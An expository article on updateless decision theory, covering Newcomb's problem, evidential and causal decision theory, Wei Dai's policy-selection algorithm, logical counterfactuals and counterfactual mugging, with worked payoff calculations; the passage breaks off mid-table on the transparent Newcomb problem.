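# Updateless decision theory: counterfactual worlds and proofs about one's own policy

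## Background: decisions that others predict, and reasoning by formal proof

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed on the discussion forum LessWrong in 2009. Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose when it prefers some outcomes to others but is unsure which outcome each option will bring. The usual method is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. When somebody else predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses, it is unclear which probabilities to use. UDT is one attempt to handle such cases. It grew out of a long philosophical dispute over a puzzle about two boxes, and much of the later work on it uses mathematical logic.

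### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the agent's choice. The opaque box holds the $1,000,000 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing if the predictor expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

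| | Opaque box full (one-boxing predicted) | Opaque box empty (two-boxing predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing pays | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| Two-boxing pays | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's own version had two opaque boxes and no figure for accuracy, only "enormous confidence" in the predictor, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). Later writers put in a number so that they could calculate. Say that the predictor is right with probability p, whichever way the agent goes. A one-boxer then finds the million with probability p, and a two-boxer finds it only when the predictor has slipped up, with probability 1 − p:

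- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

At p = 0.99 the totals are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. They are equal at p = 0.5005, so one-boxing has the higher total even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss.

But the money is already in the box or it isn't, and in either column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it does better in every state of the world. Philosophers still disagree about which argument to follow. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% favored taking both boxes and 31.2% favored taking one.

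### Evidence and causes

The calculation with p is an instance of evidential decision theory (EDT). Its standard formula, which the philosopher Brad Armendt takes from Richard Jeffrey, gives the value of an act A as

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A) · V(A & Cᵢ)

where the Cᵢ are the possible consequences and P(Cᵢ | A) is the probability the agent gives to Cᵢ on the supposition that it does A. An evidentialist in effect picks the act that would be the best news. News of one's own one-boxing is excellent news about the opaque box, so the evidentialist takes one box.

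Causal decision theorists object that an agent should try to produce good outcomes and not signs of them. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, but the first toss does nothing to the second. For Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a rational person asks of each act what would happen if she performed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the corresponding formula to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972:

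EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) · u(A & Sᵢ)

Here u is utility, the Sᵢ are states of the world, and "A > S" abbreviates "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain". The agent's act can't change a prediction made yesterday, so the probability that the opaque box would be full is the same for both acts. If that probability is q, the expected utility of one-boxing is q × $1,000,000 and that of two-boxing is q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The causal theorist therefore takes both boxes whatever q is. Lewis later wrote causal decision theory (CDT) without these conditionals, as EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · u(Kᵢ & A), where each Kᵢ is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. His version gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem.

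EDT earns more than CDT in Newcomb's problem, but *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) also describes a case in which EDT does worse, the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them fatal lung cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent that follows EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, so it gives up $1,000 for no gain in health. Some philosophers have refined EDT so that agents who follow it smoke, but those refinements also make the agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

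Causal theorists answer the charge that they end up poor by arguing that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that a theory of rationality is not at fault if its followers lose in such a case. They can even grant that a person who expects to meet the predictor would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, while holding that the act of one-boxing is still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how the agent reasons, so anybody can collect the million by predictably taking one box. They also describe a test that separates Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. A causal theorist will eagerly accept a binding commitment to one-box if it is offered before the prediction, but she will turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, because the lesion, unlike the predictor, doesn't respond to what she is going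 to do.

The two sides agree about the payoffs, so the payoffs can't resolve their dispute. They disagree about whether to evaluate a single act in circumstances that are already settled or the whole pattern of behaviour that the predictor took into account.

### Plans made beforehand and acts chosen afterwards

That disagreement is easier to see in a case where the agent observes something before it acts. A *policy* is a complete map from every observation the agent might receive to an action. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible worlds before it takes any observation into account. *Updating* takes the agent from the prior to the probabilities it holds once it has observed something, and the standard rule for updating is Bayes' law:

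P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

where h is a hypothesis and e the evidence. If a world is incompatible with the evidence, its probability drops to zero and it plays no part in any later calculation.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces a probability b that the card is High, and Alice loses b² dollars. Bob's own penalties are set so that he does best by announcing his true belief, and he reasons well about Alice. Suppose he knows that she always hides a High card and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to hide a Low one. If she shows him no card, then by Bayes' law his probability for High is (1 × ½) / ¾ = ⅔.

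As a decision tree, the game begins with a chance branch (High or Low), then on each branch Alice shows or hides, and then Bob names his number. Leaving coin tosses aside, Alice has four policies:

| Alice's policy | Loss if Low | Loss if High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show either card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show Low, hide High | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Hide Low, show High | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Hide either card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

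In the middle two rows, hiding a card doesn't help Alice, because Bob knows her policy and can infer the card from her silence. His estimate stays at b = ½ only if she hides both cards. So if Alice chooses her policy before the draw, she hides both.

Now suppose she chooses after the draw, and the card is Low. She updates on the card and stops considering the world where it is High. Showing the card costs her nothing, and no other act can do better, so she shows it. But Bob can work out that she shows Low cards, so when she draws High and doesn't show it, he can tell that it is High, and her average loss is 50¢.

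In most decision trees the two ways of choosing agree. The expected value of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation. If each term depends only on the act at that observation, the agent gets the best total by choosing the best act at each observation separately. Bob breaks that condition, because what Alice loses on the High branch depends on what she would do on the Low branch. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an agent that chooses among policies can always imitate one that updates first, since "respond to each observation in the updated way" is itself a policy. The reverse is not always possible. They call theories that choose among policies updateless. In the card game, though, an Alice who hides a Low card pays 25¢ for the benefit of an Alice with a High card, who she can see doesn't exist.

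### Agent and world as programs

How does Bob come to know Alice's policy? The neatest answer is that he has her source code, and much of the literature on UDT uses this picture. Write A() for the agent's program and U() for a *world program*, which computes the utility obtained and contains A(), or a prediction of it, as a part. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor then takes four lines:

```
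U():
    if A() = one-box:  opaque = 1,000,000   else:  opaque = 0
    if A() = one-box:  return opaque
    else:              return opaque + 1,000
```

A() appears in both the predictor's forecast and the agent's own act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these two occurrences to calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both calculators work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both display 7336, although neither affects the other.

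Demski and Garrabrant contrast an agent of this kind with someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, can press any button, and can treat the game as a function from button presses to results. An agent inside its world has no such function. Its code is fixed, it will return one particular output, and that output is itself a fact about the world. To choose well, the agent must still consider what would follow from each possible output, including those it will never return.

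The standard theories work badly here. Suppose an evidentialist agent knows its own code well enough to be certain that it will not take action a. Then P(a) = 0, and the probability of any consequence C given a is 0/0, which is undefined. Adding a little randomness makes this probability defined but still not sensible. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take its best action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent therefore associates the best action with being damaged, so it may avoid that action.

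A causal theorist avoids the division by zero by setting the agent's action directly in a graph of causes and effects. She removes the links from the action's causes to the action and leaves everything that is not an effect of the action unchanged. Suppose two copies of one deterministic program play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If q is the probability that the other copy cooperates, causal reasoning gives an expected payoff of 2q for cooperating and 2q + 1 for defecting, so both copies defect and get 1 each. The calculation includes outcomes in which the two copies act differently, which is impossible because they are identical deterministic programs.

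The philosopher Howard Sobel argued that taking both boxes is right even if the predictor is perfect, because a one-boxer who gets the million would still have done better by taking both. In the four-line program, that outcome requires A() to return one value in the forecast and another in the act. People who accept Sobel's counterfactual will two-box, while those who think a supposition about A() must apply wherever A() appears will one-box. UDT takes the second view, so the agent supposes that its program returns a given policy and works out what happens everywhere the program runs. When the world is also a program, this is a mathematical question that the agent can try to answer by proof.

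### Proof, truth and "if"

A formal system consists of an exact language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from established ones. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, lets us derive "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line.

Peano arithmetic is the standard formal system for the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the successor operation S ("the next number"), addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Two of the axioms, x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), give a short proof that 1 + 1 = 2: S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)). Kurt Gödel found a way to assign numbers to sentences and proofs, so that the claim that a given sentence has a proof becomes a statement about numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's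 *Provability Logic* explains. Programs can be encoded in the same way, so "A() = one-box" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, and an agent can search for a proof of it.

A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *sound* if it proves only true sentences. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system with the single axiom "2 + 2 = 5" and no rules is consistent, but everything it proves is false. Gödel showed that a consistent system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, one can add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. The enlarged system is consistent but unsound, because the new axiom is false. Gödel also showed that such a consistent system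 cannot prove every true sentence of arithmetic, by constructing one that amounts to "I am not provable", which is true but has no proof in the system. Löb's theorem, from the 1950s, further limits what such a system can prove about its own proofs.

In these systems, "if P then Q" is a *material conditional*, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. Whenever P is false, the whole sentence is true, whatever Q is. For example, "If 2 + 2 = 5, then 7 is even" is a true sentence of arithmetic. A related fact, the *principle of explosion*, is that every sentence follows from a contradiction. Suppose a system has proved both "7 is odd" and "7 is not odd". From "7 is odd" it can derive "7 is odd or 0 = 1". Since "7 is not odd" rules out the first option, the system can then derive 0 = 1. The same steps work with any other sentence in place of 0 = 1.

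The simplest possible agent for the Newcomb program above has "return one-box" as its entire code. For this agent, the sentence "if A() = two-box then U() = 1,000" is true, as one would expect. The sentence "if A() = two-box then U() = 5,000,000" is also true, because A() does not return two-box. Peano arithmetic proves both sentences. It easily proves that A() does not return two-box, so assuming that A() does return two-box gives a contradiction, from which anything follows by the principle of explosion.

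Going back to the causal theorist's "if the agent were to do A" does not solve the problem. On Stalnaker's analysis, such a conditional is true when its second half holds in the nearest possible world where its first half is true, and automatically true when there is no such world. A fixed program returns the same output in every possible world, so there is no world where it returns a different one, and the promise of 5,000,000 comes out true again. The agent seems to need a *logical counterfactual*, an account of what would be true if a fixed program returned an output it does not actually return. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that no satisfactory account of this kind existed.

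UDT thus raises two questions that can be answered independently. When an agent compares its policies, should it consider every world in its prior or only those that its observations have not ruled out? And how can an agent find out what each policy would lead to when its output is already a mathematical fact?

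## The rule: choose a whole policy by the prior

In the first statement of UDT, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks the reader to imagine being an agent's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and a bit string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must output another string, Y. Running S to find Y doesn't help, because the question is what S should be. So the algorithm considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z.

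If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S with input X receives Y, and anyone who knows the rest of that program can work out what it does next. Dai calls these effects computational consequences. A program might instead contain a different subroutine S′ that always gives the same output as S, or one that always gives the first bit of S's output. The choice of Y affects these programs too, and Dai calls the wider class of effects logical consequences. It includes the effect on a predictor who models the agent by her own methods. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program with S somewhere inside it.

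### Dai's algorithm

The algorithm then works as follows.

1. The programmers give S a list of world programs ⟨P₁, P₂, …⟩ and a utility function u. The function u assigns a number to each vector ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, where Eᵢ is a complete history of how Pᵢ runs.
2. S receives an input X.
3. For each possible output Y, S looks inside the world programs and forms a probability distribution P_Y over the vectors of histories. Dai assigns this step to a subroutine that he calls "mathematical intuition".
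4. S returns the output Y* that has the highest value of

Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) · u(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩)

where the sum runs over all vectors of histories.

The agent considers several world programs because it doesn't know which one describes its universe. If it values what happens in each program independently of the others, u becomes a weighted sum, p₁u₁(E₁) + p₂u₂(E₂) + …, and the weights are the agent's prior. The agent uses the input X only to identify which calls to S it is now answering, never to change these weights.

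Suppose P₃ never calls S with input X and nothing else in P₃ depends on S's answer to X. Then P₃ contributes the same amount to the sum for every Y, so the agent can ignore it. An updating agent would set p₃ to zero and rescale the other weights to add to 1, which would not change the ranking of outputs. The two methods can differ when X rules out a world that contains a prediction of what S does on X, because an updating agent drops that world while Dai's agent still counts it. This is the case in Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor in one world pays the agent for what it would give up in another.

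*Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves large parts of the design open. The biggest is the mathematical intuition. No real agent knows all the logical consequences of its output, so Dai assumes a subroutine that forms reasonable beliefs about them. Later writers tried to replace it with formal proofs or with probabilities for mathematical statements. Dai also considers it a major open problem to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about how programs run. He calls the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty, which treats an unproved theorem like a coin toss, a "temporary placeholder". He doesn't settle which programs belong on the list, either. He suggests including every mathematical structure by default, in case the physicist Max Tegmark is right that all of them exist physically, but the agent would then need solutions to the other problems in their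 most general form.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the algorithm with the gap clearly marked. The mathematical intuition becomes a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the world programs have the histories E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩ if the algorithm returns Y on input X. For each X and Y these probabilities must add up to 1. The algorithm calculates

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · u(E)

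for every Y and returns the best one. McAllister points out that M need not have access to the source code of the world programs, since the definition demands only that it supply probabilities. Two agents with the same preferences and the same list of worlds could therefore both follow the rule and still act differently, because they have different functions M.

### Two numbered copies

In February 2010 Dai published a case that his first version seemed to get wrong. Somebody copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

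Copy 1 has to estimate what follows from S(1) = A. It might conclude that S(2) = A, since both copies run the same code. By symmetry, S(1) = B would then imply S(2) = B, so both of its options seem to pay nothing. Or it might conclude that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B and that S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options then seem to pay $10, and the copy needs a way to break the tie. If it takes the first option in alphabetical order, copy 2 will do the same, because it uses the same reasoning and tie-break. Both then choose A and get nothing.

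Dai's repair was to make the agent put its input aside at first and choose a complete map from inputs to outputs. He called the repaired version UDT1.1 and the original UDT1. In McAllister's notation, the intuition now takes a map f in place of a single input and output. The algorithm calculates

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · u(E)

for every map, finds the best map f*, and returns f*(X). The input X plays no part until that last step. Each map is a policy, and the two copies have four to compare:

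| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two rows still tie, but the tie is now harmless because both copies run the same code and so break it in favour of the same row. If that is the third row, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

UDT1 can handle this case if its function M has suitable values. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A whatever copy 2 does. Then copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both beliefs are true. But somebody has to build this coordination into M beforehand. An M that made each copy certain that the other will choose B would also fit McAllister's definition, and both copies would then choose A. UDT1 therefore relies for coordination on M, the one component that nobody has specified,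 while UDT1.1 coordinates the copies by comparing policies.

Dai had met a similar difficulty years before. In *SSA and game theory* (2002), an email about how to reason when copies of oneself exist, he traced an earlier mistake to having forgotten game theory. The copies had the same preferences, but they were still several people whose decisions interacted. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 retrospective on the theory, applies the same idea to a single agent by treating the agent in each situation as a separate player in a large game. All the players share one utility function. Even players who want exactly the same thing can be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves in which no player can gain by changing only her own.

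For example, suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and then asks for either $10 or $20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Asking for $10 on both sides is an equilibrium, since changing the request on one side alone would reduce the payment to zero. UDT1 can ask for $10 if its M predicts a request for $10 on the other side. UDT1.1 compares all four policies and asks for $20 on both sides.

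The repair requires the agent to compare a huge number of policies, as *UDT1.01* explains. Suppose an agent observes one of two symbols at each step and chooses between two actions. A policy has to name an action for every possible history of observations. With 5 steps there are 31 histories, hence 2³¹ policies, about 2 billion. With 10 steps there are 1,023 histories and more than 10³⁰⁷ policies. An agent that can't restrict its possible environments has no general shortcut to the best policy, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes every other. The retrospective also objects that the prior must contain, from the start, all the information about how such environments respond to policies, and that discussions of UDT don't explain how it got there.

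### When the rule agrees with updating

In most decision trees an agent can avoid this search, because updating first leads to the same policy. Let w stand for a possible world, o for an observation and f for a policy. Assume two things:

- the probability of observing o in world w, P(o | w), is the same whatever the policy;
- when the agent observes o in w, the resulting utility depends only on w and on the act f(o).

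The expected utility of the policy is then

EU(f) = Σ_o [ Σ_w P(w) · P(o | w) · u(w, f(o)) ]

with one bracket for each observation. By Bayes' law, P(w) · P(o | w) equals P(o) · P(w | o), so the bracket for o is

P(o) · Σ_w P(w | o) · u(w, f(o))

The act f(o) appears in no other bracket, and P(o) is the same whichever act is chosen. So the best act at o is the one with the highest expected utility according to P(w | o), the probabilities that an updating agent would use.

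*The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* gives a biological version of this result. In the paper, natural selection acts on an organism's policy for responding to signals from its environment. The policy with the highest expected reproductive output picks, for each signal, the action with the highest expected output given that signal. An organism with this policy behaves as if it had beliefs and updated them, although selection acted only on the policy as a whole.

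Dai illustrates this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent watches someone draw the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw states a probability p that the next ball is red. It scores log₂ p if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if the ball is white. These scores are never positive, and the agent wants its total as close to zero as possible. The world program takes a number that fixes the order of the draws, calls S before each draw with the list of colours so far, and adds up the scores. Each of the 10! orders has equal weight.

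No instruction to update appears anywhere in this set-up. But each score depends only on the prediction the agent makes after one particular list of colours, so the total splits in the way described above. Take a list that leaves r red balls among m. In a fraction r/m of the orders that begin with this list, the next ball is red, so the best p maximises

(r/m) · log₂ p + (1 − r/m) · log₂(1 − p)

The derivative of this expression is zero at p = r/m, the Bayesian answer. In Dai's sample run, the first seven balls were red, red, white, white, red, red and red. The predictions were 5/10, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 3/6, 2/5 and 1/4, then 0 for each of the three remaining white balls.

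The total score in that run was about −7.98, and it would have been the same for any other order. There are 252 equally likely sequences of five reds and five whites, so the probabilities this policy gives to the colours that appear always multiply to 1/252, and log₂(1/252) is about −7.98. A policy of always answering ½ scores −10. Dai adds that an agent that couldn't find the rule r/m by deduction could approximate it by brute force. It would generate random maps from lists to predictions, calculate the average score of each, and keep the best.

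Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, prove a more general theorem about beliefs. They let the value of a person's beliefs depend on the actual state of the world and the probabilities she holds in that state. Under some further conditions, Bayesian updating is the only rule for changing beliefs that maximises expected value. This value doesn't depend on what she would have believed if she had seen something else, just as the agent's score in the urn example doesn't depend on the predictions it would have made after other draws.

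The split fails when the agent's act at one observation affects what another observation contributes to the sum. The payoffs can cause this, as in the card game with Bob. With the numbered copies, the payment depends jointly on f(1) and f(2).

It can also happen through the probabilities of the observations. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use a version in which the predictor puts the million in if and only if she predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing it full. She is right 99% of the time. If q is the probability that the agent finds the million, then

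EU(f) = q · (payoff when full) + (1 − q) · (payoff when empty)

An agent that has seen the million and updated on it no longer considers q, and it gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. But the policy's choice on seeing the million affects q, and therefore the weights of both terms in the expected value. If the policy is to leave the $1,000 behind, q is 0.99, and if the policy is to take it, q is 0.01. Assuming the agent takes the $1,000 whenever the million is missing, the first policy has an expected value of $990,010 and the second $11,000.

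It matters that this predictor forecasts a response to a particular observation. If she forecast only whether the agent will take one box, and filled the box accordingly, an agent that takes one box only when the million is missing would prove her wrong every time, so calling her reliable would be contradictory. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend treating every such prediction as dependent on the agent's decision rule, meaning its policy, and not on the act itself.

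### Policies and algorithms

In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the same two boxes whatever the predictor has done, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act, and updating makes no difference. UDT and CDT still recommend different acts, because only UDT treats the prediction as varying with the choice. UDT thus combines two separate ideas: choosing a policy by the prior, which Soares and Fallenstein call policy selection, and treating the choice as the output of an algorithm, which they call logical counterfactuals.

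Functional decision theory (FDT), the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, contains both ideas as well. MacDermott and colleagues separate them with a type of causal graph. An ordinary causal graph has a node D for the agent's act. They add a node D̃ for the decision rule, which determines how D responds to what the agent observes, and they draw the prediction as an effect of D̃. Write Obs for the agent's observations, E[U | …] for expected utility given what follows the bar, and "do" for setting a variable directly, as causal theorists set the act. Then the theories maximise different quantities:

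- EDT: E[U | D, Obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D), Obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃)]

FDT's calculation also needs a graph in which some arrows represent logical dependence. In such a graph, setting the rule for one copy of a program sets it for every copy.

To become updateless on this analysis, an agent must both select the rule D̃ instead of the act D and stop conditioning on the observation Obs. Suppose that, in the transparent boxes problem, the agent selects its rule but still conditions on seeing the million. The contents of the box are then fixed in the calculation, so the rule can affect utility only through the act, and taking both boxes wins by $1,000. If a causal agent instead ignores the observation but sets only the act, it cuts the link between act and rule. The prediction is then the same for both acts, and taking both boxes wins again. MacDermott and colleagues prefer "updatelessness" to "policy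 selection" because both changes are needed. They remark that it is hard even to construct a reasonable problem where selecting a rule differs from selecting an act if the agent conditions on its observation in both cases.

Combining the two choices, updating or not and three kinds of dependence, gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
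|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updatelessness alone determines the answers for the transparent boxes. It has no effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither copy observes anything before it acts. The theories differ there only over whether one copy's choice determines the other's. Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the causal graph makes the agent's rule a cause of the prediction. It defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma because, in a physical causal graph, the agent's rule does not cause the copy's rule.

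UDT itself is harder to classify. MacDermott and colleagues understand Dai to have intended an evidential theory, but think the kind of dependence he had in mind is the same as FDT's. They add that neither theory has a formal definition precise enough for a firm comparison. Dai's formula is compatible with either reading because it takes the distribution P_Y as given. Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT as choosing only the output for the current observation. In that respect it resembles UDT1, and it appears to need the same repair to handle the numbered copies. For simplicity, MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as choosing the whole rule.

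The two ideas also require different knowledge. An experimenter could in principle learn what updateless CDT requires by assigning decision rules to agents at random and recording how they fare. Updateless EDT requires only observations of agents with different rules. FDT requires knowing what would happen if a program gave a different output everywhere it runs, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say how an agent could find this out, even in principle. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

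## Worlds that contradict what the agent sees

When an agent sees a coin land heads, its prior includes a world where the coin lands tails, which was possible until the toss but which the observation has ruled out. Other worlds conflict with an observation because of the agent's own policy. For example, if a blackmailer threatens only people who would pay, a person who would refuse never receives a threat. UDT applies the same rule in both cases, but the rule is harder to interpret in the blackmail case because the agent has to choose a response to a threat that it will never see if it chooses well.

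### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes the standard example of a world that chance has ruled out. A predictor who never lies tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement when she asks for the money, after the coin has landed tails.

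Nesov rules out several ordinary reasons for paying. The agent will never meet the predictor again, so it can't be paying to build a reputation. It also had no chance to bind itself beforehand, such as by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused. In a postscript, Nesov also rules out a reason based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. The coin lands the same way in almost all branches, so the agent can't be paying to benefit counterparts who actually receive the $10,000.

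In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes the problem as a short program, with heads as the losing side and $100 in the agent's account at the start:

```
U(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin = heads and A("heads") = pay:            balance = balance − 100
    if coin = tails and Predict(A, "heads") = pay:   balance = balance + 10,000
    return balance
```

Predict(A, "heads") stands for the predictor's forecast of what A returns on the input "heads". If she is perfect, it always equals A("heads"). After tails nobody asks the agent anything, so a policy here consists of a single answer:

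| Answer to "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that updates on "heads" drops the tails column, compares losing $0 with losing $100, and refuses to pay. Dai's agent keeps the column because the tails line of the program contains a prediction of the agent's answer to "heads", so it pays. The two policies differ by $4,950 in expected value, the same figure as in Nesov's post.

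The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Let g be the probability that she forecasts payment for an agent that would pay, and h the probability that she forecasts payment for an agent that would refuse. The expected balances are

- paying: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000g) = 50 + 5,000g
- refusing: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000h) = 100 + 5,000h

Paying is better when g − h is greater than 0.01. Dai requires only that the choice to pay make a forecast of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin", and at these stakes one percentage point is enough. If the predictor makes both kinds of error equally often and is right with probability p, then g = p and h = 1 − p, so p must exceed 0.505. Her accuracy with people who pay does not by itself show whether paying is better. A predictor who expects everybody to pay is right about every payer, but g and h are then both 1, so the agent gains nothing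 by paying.

An everyday example from the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging* shows why that difference matters. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets remain, one of which must win. You are out, so a neighbour buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, and some readers thought you plainly owe him the money. Another reader asked whether he would have kept the prize if you were someone who doesn't reimburse losing tickets. If he would have given it to you regardless, then g = h = 1, and by the calculation above you have no reason to pay. You may have other reasons, such as wanting him to do you favours in future, but Nesov's version excludes those.

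The recommendation also depends on what else is in the prior. One commenter imagined a second predictor who never asks for anything and gives the agent $10,000 if she predicts that it would have refused to pay the first predictor. Let q be the prior probability that the agent's world contains the second predictor and not the first. A policy of paying then gains $4,950 × (1 − q) on average and a policy of refusing gains $10,000 × q, so paying is better only if q is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. When the first predictor asks for $100, the agent learns that it doesn't live in the second predictor's world, but UDT keeps q at its prior value. Defenders of paying replied that q should be tiny and that unusual possibilities of this sort roughly cancel, since there could just as easily be a predictor who rewards people for paying.

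That reply seems right for any sensible prior, but it means the claim "UDT pays" depends on the agent having a prior like ours. The prior must also give each side of the coin a probability of about ½, which is easier to accept for a physical coin than for a digit of π. Philosophers dispute whether an agent that knows how the coin landed should still use that ½.

### A card game with the same structure

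In counterfactual mugging, a being demands money and describes a reward nobody can check, so a reader might suspect it is a cheat. The card game with Alice and Bob avoids this distraction because nobody offers a reward and Bob only tries to guess correctly. Demski and Garrabrant call the two problems equivalent.

To see the equivalence, take an Alice who shows Low cards and let her switch to hiding both. The switch costs her 25¢ when the card is Low and saves her 75¢ when it is High, so it gains her

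½ × (−25¢) + ½ × 75¢ = 25¢

on average. A Low card corresponds to the request for $100, and the 75¢ that she saves on a High card corresponds to the $10,000.

Alice can also pay part of the price. Suppose she always hides a High card and hides a Low card with probability r. When Bob sees no card, Bayes' law gives him a probability of 1/(1 + r) that the card is High. Alice hides her card in a fraction (1 + r)/2 of all deals and loses the square of Bob's probability each time, so her average loss in dollars is

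(1 + r)/2 × 1/(1 + r)² = 1/(2(1 + r))

Her average loss is 50¢ if she never hides a Low card, about 33¢ if she tosses a coin to decide, and 25¢ if she always hides it. Every increase in r, the probability that she hides a Low card, helps her on average, even though she could have avoided any loss on each hidden Low card by showing it. This assumes that Bob's beliefs follow her actual policy. If he had a fixed opinion about how often people hide Low cards, showing one would save her money and cost her nothing on the High cards, as in the mugging when g = h.

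### Two transparent boxes and four policies

In both of these problems chance alone decides what the agent observes. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy helps to decide it, because the predictor forecasts the agent's response to a full box. If she is perfect, the world program is

```
U():
    if A("full") = one-box:  box = 1,000,000,  view = "full"
    else:                    box = 0,          view = "empty"
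    if A(view) = one-box:    return box
    else:                    return box + 1,000
```

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* notes that the agent has four policies, because it can respond differently to "full" and "empty". The last column gives their expected values when the predictor is right 99% of the time.

| Answer to "full" | Answer to "empty" | View, if she is perfect | Payoff, if she is perfect | Expected payoff at 99% |
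|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | full | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| one box | both boxes | full | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
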